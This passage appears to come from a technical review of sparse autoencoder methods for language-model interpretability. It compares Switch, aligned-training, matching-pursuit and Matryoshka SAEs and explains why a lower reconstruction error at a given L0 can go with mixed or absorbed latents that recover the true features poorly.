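The Switch SAEs' lead comes from using less computation per latent, which gave them up to eight times as many latents as the other SAEs for the same total computation. In a separate test at *k* = 32, they often reached the same MSE as TopK SAEs with about a tenth of the training compute. At equal width they were slightly worse than TopK SAEs, although the gap narrowed as the dictionaries grew.

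Mudide and colleagues suspect that Switch SAEs lose capacity by learning the same feature in more than one expert. Between 5 and 10% of the Switch SAEs' decoder directions had a near-duplicate elsewhere in the dictionary (a cosine similarity above 0.9), while TopK SAEs had none. Exact duplicates probably explain only part of the gap. If the GPT-4 scaling law applies here, losing 10% of the latents would raise the width-dependent part of the error by less than 2% at *k* = 32.

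The small size of each expert may matter more. With 128 experts, each has only 192 latents, so at an L0 of 128 the SAE has to use two-thirds of one expert's latents for each activation, even if another expert has better ones. This would fit the finding that Switch SAEs did particularly well at low L0. They also worked less well on MLP and attention outputs than on the activations passed between layers.

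### Aligned training

Aligned training restricts the encoder without changing the dictionary's width. Suppose a latent with encoder direction **e** and decoder direction **d** can reconstruct a nonzero activation **x** by itself, with no biases. Then **x** = *f***d**, where the latent's value is *f* = **e**·**x** = *f*(**e**·**d**), so **e**·**d** must equal 1.

Ordinary training doesn't enforce this. *Aligned Training* calls **e**·**d** the alignment score and finds two clusters of latents in existing SAEs, one with scores near 1 and another with scores near 0. Latents with higher scores also tended to get better automatic interpretability ratings, though the correlation was modest (0.32). The method therefore learns a free vector **a** for each latent and computes the encoder direction from it:

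$$\mathbf{e} = \mathbf{a} + \frac{1-\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{d}}{\|\mathbf{d}\|_2^2}\,\mathbf{d}$$

If **a** is (1, 0) and **d** is (0.6, 0.8), then **a**·**d** is 0.6. Adding 0.4 times **d** to **a** gives **e** = (1.24, 0.32), whose product with **d** is 1. The encoder direction **e** can still differ from the decoder direction **d**, which helps reduce interference from other latents. The tied weights that Cunningham and colleagues used are a stricter constraint. In the paper's tests, tied weights reduced the number of dead latents but made reconstruction worse.

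The main experiments used one layer each of Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents and 50 million training tokens. For SAEs with an L1 penalty, aligned training improved explained variance and loss recovered at matched L0, in both models and at all three widths. In a run on 500 million tokens for Gemma 2 2B, the aligned SAEs also beat both the researchers' own baseline and the published SAEs from *SAEBench*.

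About 20% of the latents were dead in the ordinary L1-trained SAEs with 4,096 latents, compared with almost none in the aligned SAEs. The aligned SAEs therefore had about 25% more usable latents at the same nominal width, which probably accounts for part of their lead. Comparing them with a baseline that has its own protection against dead latents would show how much of the lead remains.

The gains over newer designs are narrower. Aligned training improved TopK and BatchTopK SAEs for Gemma in what the paper calls the low-sparsity regime, a term it uses elsewhere for a low L0. Combining aligned training with *p*-annealing explained more variance than *p*-annealing alone at most sparsity levels, but *p*-annealing alone recovered slightly more loss at the highest levels. Better reconstruction didn't always make the latents more useful. In Gemma SAEs with an L0 up to about 110, ordinary training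 did slightly better on a test that removes a misleading correlation from a classifier.

### Matching-pursuit encoders

Several papers replace the one-pass encoder with matching pursuit, an algorithm that Mallat and Zhang introduced in 1993. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains the SAE with matching pursuit as its encoder, so that the dictionary adapts to it. The encoder chooses one latent at a time and subtracts that latent's contribution before choosing the next.

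The toy dictionary with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) shows the benefit. For the activation (4, 3), the first step picks the third direction with a value of 4.8, leaving a residual of (1.12, −0.84). The second step picks the first direction with a value of 1.12, which reduces the squared error to 0.71. A simple TopK encoder selects the same two latents but counts part of the activation twice, leaving a squared error of 9.

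*Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) describes this as the main advantage over TopK, since adding a latent can never increase the error. According to *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), it also lets users change the number of active latents after training without the loss of accuracy that occurs in ordinary TopK SAEs when *k* rises.

This guarantee applies to one dictionary as the search adds more latents. It doesn't imply a lower error than another method at the same L0, or even the best result possible with that dictionary. In the example, the first two directions would have reconstructed (4, 3) exactly, but the search had already selected the third.

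Matching pursuit also takes more compute, because it searches the dictionary again for each latent. A direct implementation with *k* = 32 does about 32 times the work of an ordinary encoder. Comparisons should also include the same search on the competing method's dictionary. When Rajamanoharan and colleagues did something similar for Gated and L1-trained SAEs, most of the difference between them disappeared.

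### The frontier from 2023 to 2026

The table lists the main claims of a better frontier, with the conditions under which each was made.

| Date | Change | Models | Held fixed | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | ReLU with an L1 penalty | Pythia models and a one-layer model | – | starting point |
| April 2024 | Gated | GELU-1L, Pythia-2.8B, Gemma-7B | training compute | about half the L0 of L1-trained SAEs for the same loss recovered |
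| June 2024 | TopK | GPT-2 small, GPT-4 | width | lower error than L1, about level with Gated |
| July 2024 | JumpReLU | Gemma 2 9B | width and tokens | better than Gated, level with TopK or slightly better |
| October 2024 | Switch | GPT-2 small | compute per activation | lower error than TopK, but higher at equal width |
| October 2024 | Four times the width | Llama-3.1-8B | L0 of 50 | lower error and downstream loss |
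| December 2024 | BatchTopK | GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B | width, tokens and L0 | lower error than TopK, mixed results against JumpReLU |
| 2025 | AdaptiveK | eight language models | width and data, but not L0 | lower error than seven other designs |
| 2026 | Aligned training | Pythia-160M, Gemma 2 2B | width, tokens and L0 | lower error than L1 at three widths |

Matryoshka SAEs aren't in the table because their nested dictionaries have a different purpose.

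These results can't be plotted as a single curve of progress because the Gated study measured loss recovered, Gao and colleagues measured error on activations rescaled to length one, and Llama Scope measured error against a baseline of zero. Even with one measure, the choice of model can matter more than the method. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) trained SAEs on embeddings of the same image and caption dataset. With 32 active latents, the residual was 0.19 for one text model and 0.40 for the large version of the image model DINOv2. Using 128 active latents for DINOv2 reduced its residual only to 0.32. A chart combining these results would show a large difference in quality that didn't come from how the SAEs were trained.

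Multiplying the gains from successive papers doesn't work either, because studies disagree about whether TopK or JumpReLU performs better. A reliable progress curve would need one study that trains every method on the same activations.

The matched comparisons suggest that gains over the best existing method have become smaller. Replacing the L1 penalty in 2024 roughly halved the number of latents needed for the same loss recovered. Since then, the ranking of TopK, JumpReLU and BatchTopK has varied between studies. The largest claims since 2024 have weaker support. AdaptiveK's baselines trained for only 122 steps, and aligned training improves most broadly on L1-trained SAEs, which newer designs had already beaten.

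A small reduction in error can still be equivalent to a large gain in sparsity. On the GPT-4 scaling law's curve between *k* = 32 and *k* = 128, a method that lowered the error by 10% at equal L0 would need only about half as many active latents to match the old error. The BatchTopK and aligned training papers show most of their gains only as curves, so readers can't easily make this conversion for the newest methods.

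## When the dictionary with the better score is the worse one

Karvonen and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary could have a perfect score and still be useless. Suppose every activation has its own latent, whose encoder and decoder directions both point along that activation. If the encoder keeps only the latent with the highest value on each token, it always selects the one made for that activation, and the value equals the activation's length. The reconstruction is exact with an L0 of 1, so no other dictionary on the plot can beat it. But the dictionary is only a list of activations, and no latent represents anything that different activations share.

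Nobody could train such a dictionary, and comparing dictionaries at equal width rules it out. But even two dictionaries with the same width, L0 and error can preserve different readouts, as the section on explained variance described. At equal width, the dictionary with the lower error also sometimes has the worse latents.

### Wrong latents with a lower error

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso demonstrate this in *Sparse but Wrong* with a toy model whose features they chose. It has 50 features, all at right angles to each other in a 100-dimensional space. An average of 11 are active on each input, which they call the true L0. They trained BatchTopK SAEs on it with an L0 of 5, 11 or 18.

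The SAE with an L0 of 11 learned the true features. With an L0 of 5, every latent mixed several features, and the latents for the most common features were the most distorted. With an L0 of 18, the SAE also mixed features, but many latents were still correct.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also built an SAE by hand from the 50 true directions and limited it to an L0 of 5. Its MSE was 4.88, while the trained SAE with the same L0 had an MSE of 2.73. On a plot of L0 against error, the SAE with the wrong latents therefore dominates the one with the right latents. Trained SAEs had the lower error at every L0 they tested below 11, even at 1 and 2, where their latents hardly resembled the true features.

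The comparison is slightly unfair to the correct SAE, because its decoder offset was fixed at zero while the trained SAE could learn its own. At an L0 of 5, the correct SAE leaves out about six active features per input, so each of the 50 features is missing on about 12% of inputs. An offset equal to the average missing amount would lower the error by about 12%, to about 4.3. That is still far above the trained SAE's 2.73, so most of the gap must come from mixing.

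A smaller example shows how mixing lowers the error. Suppose feature 1 occurs alone on 40% of inputs, features 1 and 2 occur together on another 40%, and neither occurs on the rest. Each feature has a value of 1 when present, and only one latent may be active at a time. The second latent points along feature 2 in both rows of the table.

| Direction of the first latent | Squared error, feature 1 alone | Squared error, both features | Average over all inputs |
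|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), correct | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| (0.83, 0.55), mixed | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

The correct latent cannot reconstruct feature 2 when both features are present, so it makes a large error in those cases. The mixed latent makes a small error whenever feature 1 is present, and squared error penalises one large error more than several small ones.

A solution that scores even better uses one latent for feature 1 and another, pointing along (0.71, 0.71), for both features together. Its error is zero with one active latent. Like the infinitely wide dictionary, it gives a common combination its own latent, but it needs no extra width.

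### Why training moves away from the correct dictionary

*Sparse but Wrong* includes two theorems about this effect, both for SAEs with no biases whose encoder and decoder use the same directions. The first covers two features at right angles and one active latent. If the features ever occur together, the SAE with the lowest expected error mixes them.

The second theorem covers any number of features. Take the correct dictionary and add a small amount ε of feature *j* to the latent for feature *i*, keeping its direction at length one. On inputs where both features are present but the SAE has no room for latent *j*, the squared error from these two features becomes

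$$\frac{(m_j-\varepsilon m_i)^2}{1+\varepsilon^2}$$

where *mᵢ* and *mⱼ* are the features' values. For small ε, this is a reduction of about 2ε*mᵢmⱼ*. On all other inputs, the added error is proportional to ε², which is much smaller.

With both values equal to 1 and ε = 0.1, the error falls from 1 to 0.80 on inputs where latent *j* is left out. It rises from 0 to 0.01 on inputs where feature *i* occurs without feature *j*, and from 0 to 0.02 where both latents are active. The mixture lowers the average error even if inputs that leave out latent *j* are quite rare, and if they were rarer still, a smaller ε would lower it. The correct dictionary is therefore not a local minimum, and gradient descent will move away from it whenever some inputs have more active features than the SAE has active latents.

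An experiment with five features supports this. Each feature was present on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 was 2, and feature 0 was correlated with the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 1.8 started from the correct solution, which ruled out poor initialisation as the cause of a bad result. Training still added a component of feature 0 to each of the other latents. The mixing increased as L0 fell further below 2, and below 1.7 the latents were too distorted to analyse.

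The theorems don't fully explain these experiments. Since both feature values are positive, the formula predicts that latents will always add some of the missing feature, even if the features are independent. In the five-feature model, the other latents added feature 0 when it was positively correlated with their own features, subtracted it when the correlation was negative, and did neither when the correlation was zero. The paper says its argument also covers the negative case, but that doesn't follow from the formula.

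The decoder offset, which the theorems leave out, is a likely explanation. If feature 0 is missing from the reconstruction equally often whatever else is active, the offset can supply the average missing amount, leaving nothing for the other latents to correct. If feature 0 is missing more often when feature 1 is active, the latent for feature 1 can lower the error by adding some of feature 0, or by subtracting some if it is missing less often. If so, mixing requires correlated features, but features in language are rarely independent.

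Negative mixing could make latents particularly confusing, because most pairs of concepts rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that a latent for French poetry might contain a negative amount of Harry Potter, just because the two seldom appear in the same text. Using this latent to steer a model towards French poetry would also push it away from Harry Potter, in a direction that may not correspond to any concept.

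Having too few active latents early in training can also do lasting damage. In the 50-feature model, an SAE that started with an L0 of 20 and gradually moved to 11 still learned the correct features, but one that started at 2 and moved up to 11 kept many wrong ones. When changing L0 during training, it is therefore safer to start above the target and lower it.

These results apply only when L0 is below the true value. At an L0 of 11, the trained SAE had both the correct latents and a low error. The correct dictionary's high error at an L0 of 5 also reflects a real weakness, because its reconstructions leave out more than half of the active features. The mixed SAE reconstructs more of each activation, but with latents that nobody can interpret individually.

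### Detecting mixed latents from the decoder

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso look for mixing in the dictionary itself. If many latents contain some of the same feature, their directions should be more alike. Their measure is the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of decoder directions:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{M(M-1)}\sum_{i<j} \left|\cos(\mathbf{d}_i,\mathbf{d}_j)\right|$$

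Suppose two latents represent different features, but each also has a component of 0.3 along a third feature, and all three features are at right angles to one another. If both latents' directions have length one, their cosine similarity is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, compared with 0 for the unmixed latents. Real features overlap slightly, so the measure never reaches zero in a language model, but widespread mixing should still raise it.

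In the 50-feature model, the measure was lowest at the true L0 of 11. It stayed lowest near there when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the features into 40 dimensions, which forced the features to overlap. With only 25 latents for the 50 features, the minimum moved to an L0 of about 7.6, the average number of active features among the 25 most common. The correct L0 therefore depends on both the data and the dictionary's width, and a wider SAE should normally have a higher L0.

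They then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 7 of Llama 3.2 1B, using 500 million tokens per SAE. In both models, the measure rose sharply as L0 fell below about 200. Sparse probing, which trains a classifier to detect a known concept from just a few latents, also worked best at an L0 of about 200. The probing benchmark has more than 100 tasks, so the agreement doesn't depend on one or two concepts.

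Most public SAEs may then be too sparse. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that most SAEs listed on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring them, have an L0 below 100. Studies that compare methods at an L0 between 20 and 200 would also be comparing them mostly in the range where mixing features lowers reconstruction error.

The evidence from language models is less conclusive than the toy results, because nobody knows the models' true L0. For Llama, the similarity curve has a clear minimum. For layer 5 of Gemma, the curve is almost flat over a wide range above the bend at 200, and its minimum is somewhere in that range. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore recommend the measure for ruling out values that are clearly too low, not for finding an exact optimum. At layer 12 of Gemma, the minimum was near 200 for BatchTopK SAEs but between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU SAEs. Probing performance also varied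 only modestly, with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) differing by less than 0.1 over the whole range of L0.

A single correct L0 may not exist. In the Gemma SAE with an L0 of 750, most decoder directions seemed less mixed than in the one with an L0 of 200, but some seemed more mixed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that 750 was too high for some latents and too low for others.

The best L0 also varies across other tests. Karvonen and colleagues recommend an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise between their measures. Lower values often made latents easier for people to interpret, whereas two tests of whether an SAE separates related concepts gave their best scores at L0 values above 400.

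### Low error with too many active latents

Low error can also be misleading when L0 is above the true value. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained a toy network to compress 32 features into activations with 8 entries. The network represented 22 of the features well and dropped the other 10. Bal then trained SAEs with 128 latents on these activations and counted a feature as recovered if some decoder direction had an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with it. The figures are averages over three seeds.

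| SAE | L0 | Squared error | Features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, *k* = 4 | 4.0 | 0.0106 | 100% |
| L1-trained | 4.4 | 0.0143 | 77% |
| TopK, *k* = 9 | 9.0 | 0.0006 | 23% |
| L1-trained | 10.7 | 0.0033 | 23% |
| TopK, *k* = 13 | 12.9 | 0.0003 | 11% |
| L1-trained | 14.7 | 0.0031 | 15% |

Raising *k* from 4 to 13 made the error about 34 times smaller, but the share of features recovered fell from 100% to 11%. This differs from the result in *Sparse but Wrong*, because each feature is present on only 5% of inputs. The average input has 1.6 active features, so all these SAEs use too many latents. An SAE with *k* = 13 uses more latents than the activation has entries, so it can reconstruct activations accurately from directions that have little to do with the features.

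The dictionaries with *k* = 13 and *k* = 4 are both on the frontier, so the plot doesn't rank one above the other. But *k* = 13 has the lower error and *k* = 4 the lower L0, so someone who cared mainly about accuracy would wrongly choose *k* = 13. Near an L0 of 4, where the TopK and L1-trained SAEs are closely matched, TopK had the lower error and recovered more features. At the other end of the table, TopK's error was ten times lower than the L1-trained SAE's, but its recovery was no better.

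The 11% figure also failed to replicate. When Bal retrained the SAEs with a procedure designed to give the same result every time, the one with *k* = 13 recovered 18 of the 22 features, or 82%. Bal says the new procedure led to different weights. The repeat used only one seed, but a score that can move from 11% to 82% is weak evidence of how much recovery worsens.

Recovery can be misleading too. In the repeat, the SAE with *k* = 4 recovered all 22 features, but the latents matched to two of them never activated when the feature was present alone. Each of these two features points in almost exactly the opposite direction to another feature, and the SAE had learned one latent for the pair. Since a latent can't be negative, it activated for only one of the pair, but the score ignores sign and counted both as recovered. With *k* = 13, three of the 18 recovered features had the same problem.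 Without these cases, the counts are 20 and 15. The sparser SAE is still better, but by much less than in the original figures.

### Matryoshka SAEs

Latents that fail to activate when they should can also lower L0. Suppose one latent represents words starting with S and another represents the word "short". Both should be active on "short". But if the direction for "short" also includes the direction for words starting with S, the first latent can stay off without changing the reconstruction. This lowers L0, so the SAE moves to a better position on the plot, but a researcher who uses the first latent to find words starting with S will miss "short". This is called feature absorption. Karvonen and colleagues describe how such a latent might activate on 95% of words starting with S and miss the rest for no apparent reason.

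Matryoshka SAEs discourage absorption by training nested dictionaries. The main loss adds up the squared errors of several reconstructions:

$$\sum_{m\in\mathcal{M}} \|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}_m\|_2^2$$

Here **x̂**ₘ uses only the first *m* latents. *SynthSAEBench* sets *m* to 128, 512, 2,048 and 4,096. The first 128 latents have to reconstruct each activation as well as they can alone, so they tend to represent common, general features. If the latent for words starting with S is among them and the latent for "short" comes later, the S latent has to activate on "short", because the smallest reconstruction can't use the "short" latent. The full dictionary's reconstruction error is somewhat higher as a result, since training no longer minimizes that error alone.

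*SynthSAEBench* can test whether this is worthwhile because its artificial activations come from known features. It uses 768 dimensions and 16,384 features, some of which are correlated and many of which are arranged in hierarchies. The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, since an SAE for a language model probably also has fewer latents than the model has features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared five SAE designs at matched L0, using a controller to reach the target L0 where they couldn't set it directly.

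Two metrics measured recovery. The first pairs each latent with a different true feature and averages the cosine similarities of the pairs. The second treats each latent as a detector for the feature it most resembles and calculates an F1 score.

Matryoshka SAEs had the best scores on both measures of feature recovery, with a peak F1 of about 0.88, but they explained relatively little of the variance. SAEs with a matching pursuit encoder explained the most variance but recovered features poorly. Since the L0 values matched, the plot would rank these two designs in the wrong order.

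Another experiment suggests why matching pursuit has such low reconstruction error. Reducing the number of dimensions from 1,536 to 256 makes the features overlap more, which should make them harder to separate. Explained variance fell for every design except matching pursuit, where it rose even though both recovery scores fell. *SynthSAEBench* concludes that the more powerful search exploits accidental overlaps between features, using latents that happen to fit an activation even though their features are absent. Bricken and colleagues had a related worry in 2023 when they chose a simple encoder over stronger search methods.

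The plot didn't misplace every design, since BatchTopK and JumpReLU fell between Matryoshka and matching pursuit on both error and recovery. The artificial data may also favour Matryoshka SAEs, because it contains the kind of hierarchy they were designed for. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the strength of each feature vary much more between inputs, standard L1-trained SAEs had the highest cosine similarities with the true features.

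No SAE design recovered the features perfectly. Supervised classifiers trained directly on the activations to detect the 4,096 most common features had an average F1 of 0.974, so the activations contained the information needed to detect these features, but the SAEs did not fully separate it.

### The same disagreement in language models

In Karvonen and colleagues' comparison of seven designs on Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka SAEs were only fifth on the frontier at an L0 below 100, between Gated SAEs and those trained with *p*-annealing. (Fidelity here means loss recovered.) Yet the paper ranks Matryoshka SAEs best on five of its eight measures:

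- absorption, which checks whether latents for first letters fail on some words
- sparse probing, which tests whether a single latent can detect a known concept
- RAVEL, which tests whether editing latents can change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing another, such as the language its people speak
- spurious correlation removal, which tests whether switching off a few latents can remove an unwanted association, such as gender, from a classifier for professions
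- targeted probe perturbation, which tests whether switching off the latents for one class leaves the other classes unaffected

The advantage was 30 to 40% on absorption and spurious correlation removal, much larger than the gap on the frontier. In an online summary, Karvonen and colleagues describe the sparse probing result slightly more cautiously, as "near best".

The advantage of Matryoshka SAEs appeared mainly at an L0 of 40 to 200 and often disappeared above that. It was clearest in dictionaries with about 65,000 latents and smaller or absent in narrower ones. In Pythia-160M, Matryoshka SAEs had no advantage at removing spurious correlations, possibly because such a small model represents concepts like professions only weakly. Two of the five measures, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, failed Chanin's reliability checks.

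Widening dictionaries from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents also improved some scores and worsened others. Loss recovered and automatic interpretability scores generally improved for every design. Absorption got worse for all of them, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs, and most designs also became worse at removing spurious correlations. Wider dictionaries tend to split general features into specific ones, which helps reconstruction but can spread one concept over many latents.

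The alternative measures can also mislead. In an early version of the benchmark, standard ReLU SAEs seemed to have less absorption than other designs. After Karvonen and colleagues improved how they trained the ReLU SAEs, those SAEs had the most absorption of all. The researchers think the early result came from a high share of dead latents. Choosing a dictionary by its absorption score alone would have meant choosing a poorly trained one.

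ReLU SAEs were the weakest design on both the frontier and the other measures. They had the lowest loss recovered, and every other design also beat them on absorption, RAVEL, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation. This fits Karvonen and colleagues' view that a good curve is necessary but not sufficient. A large deficit on the frontier is a warning sign, but a small lead over another good design is weak evidence of better latents.

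Reconstruction also measures the whole dictionary, while tests with labels cover only the small fraction of latents whose concepts someone has labelled. A dictionary with a few hundred excellent latents for professions, first letters and countries could do well on those tests while leaving most of each activation undescribed, which would show up as a high reconstruction error.

### Words with several meanings

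*Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) tests whether SAEs for GPT-2 small distinguish the meanings of a word. It uses 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. In half the pairs the word has the same meaning in both sentences, and in the other half it has different meanings, as with "space" in a sentence about astronauts and one about teeth. For each pair, the paper checks whether the same latent is most active on the shared word in both sentences. Ideally, the latent is the same when the meanings match and different when they don't.

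ReLU SAEs had the highest F1 score, followed by JumpReLU and then TopK, even though researchers developed JumpReLU and TopK to improve on ReLU's trade-off between L0 and reconstruction error. Minegishi and colleagues conclude that SAEs with a better trade-off don't necessarily have latents with clearer meanings.

The F1 score is a questionable basis for that ranking, because it counts only pairs with the same meaning and the same latent as successes. An SAE whose most active latent identifies the word regardless of context would use the same latent in every pair, which gives a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.67. Another SAE might use the same latent in 60% of the pairs with matching meanings and different latents in 70% of the others. It would be right on 65% of pairs, compared with 50% for the first SAE, but its F1 would be only 0.63. The score can therefore favour SAEs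 that don't distinguish meanings at all.

The test also uses only the most active latent. If that latent represents the word and the second most active one represents its meaning, the SAE has separated the two properly but gets no credit. This could lower some designs' scores for reasons unrelated to the quality of their latents.

Minegishi and colleagues also report specificity, the share of pairs with different meanings in which the most active latents differ. Specificity generally rose in deeper layers of GPT-2, while squared error got worse. GPT-2 probably separates a word's meanings more clearly in later layers, so this result may reflect the model more than the SAEs. It still shows that higher error in a deeper layer isn't a sign that the latents there are less meaningful. Minegishi and colleagues present their test as a complement to the usual trade-off.
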